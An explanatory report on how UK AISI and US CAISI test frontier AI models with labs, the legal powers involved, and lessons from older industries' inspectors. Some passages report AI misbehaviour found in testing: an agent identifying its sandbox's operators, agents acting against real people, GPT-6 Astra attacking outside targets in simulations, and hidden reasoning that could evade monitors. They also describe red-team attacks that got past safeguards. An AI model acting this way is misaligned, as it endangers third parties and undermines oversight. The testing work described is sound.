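# Everyday working relationships between AI safety institutes and frontier labs

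## Who tests frontier AI models for governments, and with what powers?

Government bodies test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for dangerous abilities and weak protections, often before the public can use them. The best-known of these bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Neither is a regulator, and both test mostly by agreement with the companies that build the models. Recent laws give other authorities some power to demand information, restrict a model or fine its maker.

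Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the companies known as frontier labs. Frontier labs usually offer access to a trained model through their own app or through a connection that other firms build into their software. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Labs also use safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from giving dangerous help. They train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban accounts that misuse it. When a lab releases a model, it publishes a system card that reports the model's tests and risks. Most frontier labs also have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger protections become due. The lab writes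 the framework itself and, in most cases, also judges whether a model has reached a threshold.

Governments want to test new models before release because a model can reach users around the world at once, and its developers do not fully know what it can do until someone tests it. Early British results supported this reasoning fairly well. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, reported in an account of its methods that it had put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In work with the company Faculty AI, users got past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting.

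An evaluator is a person or body that runs such tests. Evaluators often ask for a helpful-only model, a version without its trained refusals, so that they can test abilities the refusals would hide. Several terms from research on inspectors, the officials who check firms in older industries against safety or environmental rules, also apply to AI testing. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose what to check, how to read a rule and how to respond to a breach. AISI uses discretion when it chooses which models to test. It has said that it cannot test them all, so it chooses by estimated risk, using factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely people will be able to use the model. Information asymmetry means that a firm knows much more about its product than the official who judges it. Capture occurs when an official body shifts towards the interests or outlook of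 the firms it oversees.

### The British institute

Prime minister Rishi Sunak and technology secretary Michelle Donelan launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its role was to evaluate advanced models, promote safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers, who planned to work on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, AI's effects on society, systems that act with little supervision, and the strength of safeguards.

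The institute described itself as "a secondary check", declined to designate any system as safe, and left responsibility for release decisions with the companies. A year after the launch, its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models and that its tests were not "government safety certificates". They also reported that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence.

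On 14 February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. In its first months, the institute had studied whether a model gave teenagers different career advice according to sex and class. The government now said the institute would set aside bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including crime. The institute still needs developers' consent to test their models. OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra to test before release in September 2026, while Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 that same month (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

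### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards within the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao found the secretary's statement somewhat contradictory because it said the centre would uphold national security standards that would not limit innovators.

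The centre was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it signed its current agreements and did most of its testing as CAISI.

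The US centre's mandate combines testing with promotion. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for back doors and other hidden behaviour. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These duties give the centre reasons to stay on good terms with the firms it tests, though they alone are no evidence that its findings have been affected.

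The centre is small for the work it does. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which would make AISI's budget roughly $80 million. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the directorship after four days. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since.

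Control over the centre's work is also unsettled. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Meanwhile, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings would be altered or muted, while others thought the change might bring the centre more prominence and money.

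### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were to give it major new models before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, argues that the agreements had two gaps: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not include every frontier company.

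CAISI narrowed the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also said that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding, which are not normally enforceable in court.

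Under these agreements CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the labs. Officials from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement did not set a standard that models had to pass. Its stated aims were shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of what the models can do.

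Anthropic has separate agreements with CAISI and AISI, and its account of them gives an idea of what a lab will share when no statute obliges it to. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic described giving both bodies several early versions of the filters that protect its models against attempts to bypass their refusals. Government testers found a range of vulnerabilities, some before deployment and some after.

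Evaluators can download models with published weights, so they don't need the developer to give them access. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, this way after its release in June 2026. The developer's consent matters when an evaluator wants to see a model before release or without its safeguards.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that added a second testing channel, this one under the security agencies. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things.

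One is a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The agencies also set a threshold of ability, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A lab can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the designation. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. There is no minimum period of government access, and the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come some time before the public release.

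Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be designated for being useful in making a biological weapon. The order does not name CAISI. It gives a consulting role to CAISI's parent, NIST, although Reuters described CAISI as playing a part in the resulting framework. Within days of the signing, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

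The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA director's authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside check for errors. It proposed bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, while the government would still make the final decision.

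Outsiders cannot easily settle these arguments, because the framework is secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House announced in early August that the agencies had finished it on time, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that the government was inviting labs rather than compelling them. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and by then a coalition from left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that mainly big companies had been able to read it, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A smaller developer would have to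 prepare for a review whose terms its larger competitors already knew.

### Export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the US government in effect shut down two Anthropic models, using a power unrelated to either testing channel. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release of the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest, without success. On 12 June Lutnick sent the company a letter under export-control law requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models, with penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. A second letter, on 26 June, let selected partners use Mythos 5 again.

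The directive's legal basis is uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had for years advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. One of Anthropic's customers sued to have the directive set aside.

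Still, the letter changed what "voluntary" means in practice. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. CAISI cannot stop a release, but another office may use its findings to do so, and a lab has to consider this when deciding whether to decline a test.

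### Binding law

The European Union has the broadest formal powers. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can require documents from providers. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model itself and demand access, including to the source code. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model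 in the EU market, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that has met its duties can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to test or approve it.

American state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, report on each new model at release (including how far outside evaluators took part), and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lab that departs from its own framework therefore breaks the law, although the lab chooses most of what the framework contains. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect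 on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers of the same size but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones. Illinois will add compulsory outside audits from 2028.

No authority in Britain, the United States or the EU has a general right to approve a frontier model before release. The powers that did exist in December 2026 were these:

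| Body | Demand a model? | Block a release? | Fine a lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | No | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | No | No | No |
| NSA and partner agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No |
| US Commerce Department, under export controls | No | In part: it has required licences for foreign access, on a disputed legal basis | Yes, for breaching the controls |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, in order to check compliance or investigate systemic risk | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, but holds no advance veto | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
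| California, under SB 53 | No | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Yes, up to $1 million for a first violation |

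## What happens during a pre-deployment test?

A pre-deployment test starts with an agreement between the lab and the evaluators. The evaluators then prepare their tests, get the model for a limited time, run the tests and tell the lab what they found before it releases the model. The lab can then fix weaknesses, and it may describe the findings in its system card. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of that work took place after release, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

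Readers have to piece the procedure together from several documents. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) is the fullest description by an evaluator. The British and American institutes published two joint test reports before the end of that year, and in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described their regular dealings with the evaluators.

### Preparing for the test

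General agreements come before testing. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a partnership with Microsoft (May 2026) that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. An existing relationship does not guarantee access to the next model. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI after working with it for more than a year. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a report that the decision caused concern inside the British government.

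Once a test is likely, the evaluators have to keep it secret, because they learn about unannounced products and how to get dangerous help out of a model. In 2024 AISI divided its staff into groups by role, each with a named list of members, and gave each group only the information it needed. It used one code name for the company and another for the test, so that messages about the work would reveal little to anyone outside the testing team.

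Secrecy has become harder to keep since then, partly because models can work out where they are. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which it ran an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. After an incident in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations, AISI described on 1 October 2026 how it had changed the security of its evaluations and what work remained.

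UK AISI also wrote much of its report before it had the model. Staff designed, reviewed and approved the experiments in advance, along with a draft covering the background, the tasks, the scoring method and the kinds of headline statement to expect. They left the final prompts and settings open because they could tune these only once they had the model. UK AISI called this preregistration, a term from science for fixing a study's plan before collecting the data. It said it did this to reduce the work during a short testing period and to give research directors and outside advisers enough time to check quality.

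Preregistration should also make it harder for a lab to influence the findings, because the evaluators have already decided how they will present a good or bad result. However, AISI did not describe publishing the plans, and without them outsiders cannot compare the final report with what the evaluators intended.

### The three tiers

AISI's 2024 approach sorted tests into three tiers, so that quick tests would show where slower ones were worth the effort:

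| Tier | What evaluators do | When they use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Run automated tests across many areas | To look for possible problems quickly | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Tune prompts by hand, develop new attacks on safeguards, bring in some experts | When light tests suggest a clear advance on earlier models in a dangerous area | One to two weeks |
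| 3, elevated | Run full expert testing and sometimes studies with human volunteers | After a large jump in ability or worrying results at the standard tier | Several weeks |

The human studies at the elevated tier measure "uplift", which is how much better people do a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. These studies come closest to showing how much a model would help someone misuse it, but they are slow and expensive. Based on AISI's figures, testing a model at all three tiers in turn would take well over a month.

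If the light tests miss a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the slower work that might find it. AISI listed such false negatives among its open questions in 2024, when it called the tiers a work in progress. In 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models succeeded at more cyber tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, so a quick run with little computing power can understate what a model can do. The two labs' accounts from 2025 describe continuous work on safeguards and do not mention tiers.

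### What AISI asks for

AISI's 2024 list of needs began with the version of the model the lab planned to release and a helpful-only version. AISI also wanted to switch safeguards on and off so that it could compare the model's full abilities with what a user could reach. The list also included fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not.

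AISI also asked for regular technical discussions, before and during the test, with the lab staff who knew the model best. These staff could explain which prompting methods worked and what safeguards the lab planned. AISI wanted the lab's own test results as well, to check its measurements against them. If a lab's researchers had got a model to complete a task and AISI had not, AISI was probably using the model badly.

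AISI also wanted to limit what it revealed to labs. It asked them to guarantee that they would not log its tests, because a lab that kept the questions could train a later model on them, even by accident, and that model's scores would mean little. AISI wanted to share enough for the lab to trust its results and fix problems, but not its full methods. Both sides have sensible reasons to withhold some information even as they ask each other for openness.

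Finally, AISI wanted enough time to test thoroughly, check the results and report to the lab before release. One option was to do most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the final model, but AISI did not yet know how similar the two would have to be.

### Running the tests

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe four steps that evaluators took once the model arrived in their joint technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff first tried the model on a development set, a group of practice tasks, and read the results by hand for faults that might make it look weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment. Next they ran the full set of tests. Finally, they reviewed the results, corrected a few bugs they found in the tasks, and wrote up the findings. The practice tasks need to be separate because evaluators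 who tune a model on the tasks they later score will overstate its ability.

Some tests are sets of questions. Another model usually grades the answers, and a person checks the grades. In other tests, the model being tested works as an agent. The evaluators' software sends it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The model replies with its next action, such as a command to run. The software carries out that command inside a sandbox, adds the result to the record and sends it all back. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

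The American institute tested OpenAI's o1 and comparison models on 40 hacking challenges from public competitions. It gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and capped each attempt at 100 messages. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, and the best comparison model solved 35%. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose help a private evaluator would find hard to arrange, also read the transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were.

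The o1 test also shows that an early version can complicate the work. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for release and made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff used part of the short testing period to deal with these problems. They rebuilt their agents so that the model could recover from its errors, ran the full set of tests, found more faults, fixed what they could and ran everything again. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions.

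### Contact with lab staff

Both labs published their accounts on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two separate projects. In the UK project, which began in May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with informal meetings about once a week.

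OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for harmful content. OpenAI turned off some protections during testing, including the system that bans accounts, and built custom configurations in response to AISI's findings. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again.

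The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to retrain the filters that detect harmful content. OpenAI did not say how many fixes of each kind it made or whether any reported weakness remained.

The American project dealt with the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later tested the released product. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with an attack on the AI agent, which succeeded about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Because the product was already on sale, this does not show how quickly a lab repairs a weakness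 found before launch.

Anthropic reported even closer contact, with daily communication channels during "critical phases" and frequent technical sessions. It gave government testers a range of systems, from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them, so that they could develop an attack on the easiest version and refine it against harder ones. It also gave them descriptions of the safeguards' design, records of known weaknesses and detailed rules on prohibited content. The testers could see the filters' scores as they worked, so they could tell how close an attempt had come to getting through. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. It restructured its safeguards in response to one attack, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it.

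By 2025, the labs were supplying much of what AISI had asked for a year earlier, but neither account mentions fine-tuning access or a promise not to log the tests. A full ban on logging would be awkward when evaluators are testing safeguards, because user monitoring is one of the safeguards they need to test.

These accounts are good evidence of how the two sides work together but weaker evidence of how well they do so, because the labs wrote them, chose the examples and had an interest in showing problems they had solved. The evaluators added little. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the labs gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' posts. CAISI (2025) did much the same in a short notice two weeks later.

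OpenAI also wrote in its post that AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. According to the post, by the end, an attack that worked across many harmful requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. AISI publicly pointed readers to the post, but outsiders can't tell whether AISI's own report to OpenAI included reservations that the post left out.

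### From findings to publication

In 2024 the evaluators published their findings themselves. They gave Anthropic their initial results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it released the model on 22 October, and published their report four weeks after the release. The o1 report came out 13 days after that model's release. Both reports include AISI's usual caveat that a test does not certify a model as safe.

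The joint reports included findings unfavorable to the labs. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, UK AISI found that users could "routinely" get around the version of the safeguards it tested, and US AISI got a similar result using publicly known methods. UK AISI kept its biology results for that model private. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 shows no further joint report of this kind on an American lab's model, but it has published its own evaluations, including two in spring 2026 on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

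Labs report outside testers' findings in their own system cards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, for instance, has a short section on external testing just before its account of the release decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives AISI more space, with one passage on the model's behaviour and another on how easily people could monitor it. Both passages attribute the findings to AISI and list limitations. Neither says who drafted it or whether AISI approved the text, though some sentences, such as those on AISI's plans for further tests, must be based on what the institute told OpenAI.

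AISI built a new test for the passage on behaviour after models attacked real open-source software projects. It gave GPT-6 Astra a hard hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. No real system was at risk. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI was still investigating how much this affected its actions when the card came out.

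The second passage reports that Astra could do much more than its predecessor without writing out its reasoning, which could help it evade monitors that read that reasoning. AISI had not tested whether Astra evaded them. It could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The card does not state how long AISI had. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them.

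OpenAI reported these findings plainly, but it also decided how prominent they would be. In the overview at the top of the card, OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests, and leaves out AISI's results on attacks. On 28 September, 25 days after the card appeared, AISI published its own post. According to the summary in UK AISI's list, Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The AISI passages in the card do not include that comparison, perhaps because AISI finished it later. A model can improve on most tests and get worse on one, but someone who read only the card would not have learned that Astra did worse than earlier models on this test.

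| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | OpenAI o1 (2024) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | "Limited", length not given | "Limited", length not given | "Limited", length not given; AISI left some tests unfinished |
| What testers received | A pre-release version with built-in safeguards | An early version without all its protections and with faults in tool use | A version whose full reasoning they could read |
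| Subjects covered | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | Behaviour and ease of monitoring |
| Who worded the findings | The two institutes | The two institutes | The card attributes them to AISI but does not name the drafter |
| First publication | By the institutes, 28 days after release | By the institutes, 13 days after release | By OpenAI at release; AISI's post followed 25 days later |

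### What the two sides bargain over

The evaluators and the lab have to agree on dates, access, scope, wording and publication. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable.

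The schedule favours the lab, which decides when the model is ready and when to release it. Every extra day of testing may mean lost sales or a lost lead over a competitor. Evaluators can prepare in advance or start on an earlier version, but the o1 test shows the drawback of starting early. Continuous work of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 eases the time pressure, since much of it can happen outside the weeks before a launch.

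Access is difficult to agree on because each side needs information the other wants to protect. A lab risks leaks when it shares unreleased safeguards or a model's full reasoning, and evaluators risk spoiling their tests when they share their questions. OpenAI asks the private companies that attack its safeguards for records of their attempts, so it can reproduce the attacks and fix the weaknesses. AISI, however, wants to keep its full methods private. Evaluators could share their successful attacks, since a lab can repair a safeguard only if it knows how the attack worked, and keep their capability questions private.

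UK AISI argued in 2024 that choosing which risks to test is part of what makes an outside evaluator independent. Yet its 2025 work on biological safeguards used OpenAI's definition of misuse. This made the findings easy to act on, but it meant that a dangerous answer would not count as a failure if OpenAI's policy allowed it. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that companies disagree about which requests are harmful, as do the United States and Britain.

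Wording and publication come last, when the evaluators have the least time and the lab is about to launch. A lab can decide what goes into its system card. An institute can publish separately, as AISI did with Astra, but it has to leave out details that would help attackers or expose commercial secrets. It will also want access to the lab's next model. CAISI has less freedom, given the reported order to stop publishing its evaluations. Even the private report to the lab may be incomplete. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings related to national security.

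## How do inspectors in other industries decide what is safe enough?

Inspectors in older industries mostly decide what is safe enough by negotiating with the firm. They start from a written rule, judge what the firm is willing and able to do, and agree on improvements and a deadline. Researchers studying British inspectors around 1980 found this pattern in water pollution, environmental health and factory safety, even where the law let officials prosecute at once. American inspectors followed the rules more closely and punished more often, but they also bargained.

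Later experiments found that inspectors often disagree about the same premises. Yet officials who are free to choose where to look can find worse offenders than they would on a random schedule.

### Field studies of inspectors

Much of this research borrows the term "street-level bureaucracy" from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argued that police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other officials who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out. They have too many cases, too little time and conflicting goals, so they develop routines and shortcuts, which are in effect the policy for the people they deal with. Lipsky drew on evidence from many public services and did not follow a particular inspectorate.

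*Environment and Enforcement* (Hawkins, 1984), one of the closest studies of an inspectorate, examines water pollution control in England. Hawkins used participant observation in two Regional Water Authorities, going out with officers as they worked, over a period of between two years and 30 months (descriptions of the book differ). Hawkins distinguished two opposite styles of enforcement. Officials with a sanctioning style ask whether someone broke the law and whom to punish, while those with a compliance style use persuasion and bargaining to stop the harm and keep it from recurring. The water officers mostly bargained and treated prosecution as a last resort.

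In *The Reasonable Arm of the Law?* (1988), the British sociologist Bridget Hutter found that environmental health officers, who check things like food hygiene for local councils, relied on negotiation, bargaining, education and advice. *Statutory notices*, a later textbook chapter for the profession, treats this approach as typical of environmental regulation. Hutter also saw differences within this compliance style, as Julia Black explained in *Managing Discretion* (2001), a survey of research on enforcement. Persuasive officers coaxed firms and patiently explained the law over a long period. Insistent officers also taught and negotiated, but were less patient and turned to sanctions sooner. In *Compliance* (1997), Hutter extended the work to factory, air pollution and railway inspectors in England and Wales in the 1980s.

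In *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan (1982) drew on extensive interviews with officials and businesses in a wide range of US regulatory programmes. They argued that flexible enforcement worked best and that American agencies too often produced "regulatory unreasonableness" by applying generally sensible requirements to sites where they made little sense.

Neither style describes every agency. In 1987 John Braithwaite and two colleagues compared 101 Australian regulators on 127 variables. According to Black, they found that most made perfunctory checks against the rulebook and occasionally imposed perfunctory penalties. The British inspectors visited firms on their own initiative and spent time advising them, so they may represent the most conscientious form of negotiation. The field studies are better evidence of how officials reach decisions than of whether bargaining makes rivers cleaner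 or workplaces safer.

### How an inspector and a firm reach agreement

Inspectors usually start with a rule that doesn't define what is safe enough. A 1951 Act made it an offence to pollute an English river without consent, even unintentionally, but gave officers almost no guidance on how to apply it. *Compliance Without Coercion* (1985), Reiss's review of Hawkins's book, explains that each water authority negotiated limits with firms site by site and set them in the licences it granted. Firms could later bargain over how soon to meet those limits.

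Even an agreed limit was hard to meet all the time. Supervisors forgot to pass on instructions, and experienced staff left or went on holiday, so large plants were bound to let something through eventually. Officers tolerated discharges that stayed within reasonable bounds, did not attract public attention and did not encourage repeat offences. Hawkins concluded that, in practice, pollution was whatever required an officer to act.

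The officer then assessed the polluter. Officers sympathised with family farms, most of which were modest businesses, because farm pollution was often expensive to remedy, but they also expected farmers to be especially stubborn. More generally, inspectors considered a firm's record, its honesty with the agency, the attitude of its staff and its ability to pay. Some of their evidence was weak. Hutter found that inspectors might judge a company's finances by the size of the cars in its car park.

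In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz sorted firms into three types, which other researchers adopted. "Amoral calculators" break the rules when it pays. "Political citizens" normally obey, but may resist a rule they find unreasonable. "Organisationally incompetent" firms mean to obey but lack the knowledge or internal control to do so. Inspectors generally thought amoral calculators were rare and most breaches came from ignorance or incompetence. That belief may have been partly convenient for them. In a 1983 study that Black quotes, Richardson and colleagues noticed a "striking coincidence" between officers' preference for cooperation and their tendency to blame breaches on causes that cooperation could fix.

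Next, the two sides agreed on a plan and a date. Some sites did not suit the most effective controls, so the officer accepted a compromise that left more pollution in the river. The officer also had to find someone who could speak for the firm and make sure that colleagues kept the promise, which was difficult in a large organisation. A firm that could afford the work but had not done it got less time. Until the deadline, the officer treated the firm as compliant enough. Inspectors used several working definitions of compliance, which Black collected mainly from Hawkins and Hutter:

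| Working definition | What the inspector accepts |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | The state the inspector is aiming for, which may be above the legal minimum |
| Temporary compliance | Conditions below the standard, for a limited time, while the firm improves |
| Sanctioned non-compliance | A breach of the rule's wording that still achieves the rule's purpose |
| Aggregate compliance | Occasional breaches by a firm that complies on the whole |

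The first row matters because negotiation can also raise the standard. An inspector who thinks a firm can do better may press it to go further than the law requires.

Throughout the process, the officer held prosecution in reserve. The water officers often bluffed, exaggerating the chance and severity of a penalty, because real penalties were light and legal action was slow. Going to court also meant giving up control of the case. Officers feared that magistrates, some of them farmers or businesspeople, would side with the firm. Even if the officers won, a court might read the rule less strictly than they did, which would weaken their position in later cases. They were most likely to prosecute when the harm was serious, the firm kept failing to act or its conduct seemed morally blameworthy. Later theorists developed this idea of a threat held in reserve into the "enforcement pyramid", in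 which officials move from persuasion to punishment in stages.

A threat works only if the firm believes it. Large companies tend to know the law and the likely penalties, so they are harder to bluff. A penalty can also be too drastic to be credible. Black's example is revoking British Telecom's licence, which everyone knew the regulator would almost certainly never do. Reiss saw a danger in the bluffing itself. If legislators give officers a duty without adequate means to carry it out, officers become more likely to misuse their authority. Reiss recommended giving officers suitable powers and holding them accountable for how they used those powers.

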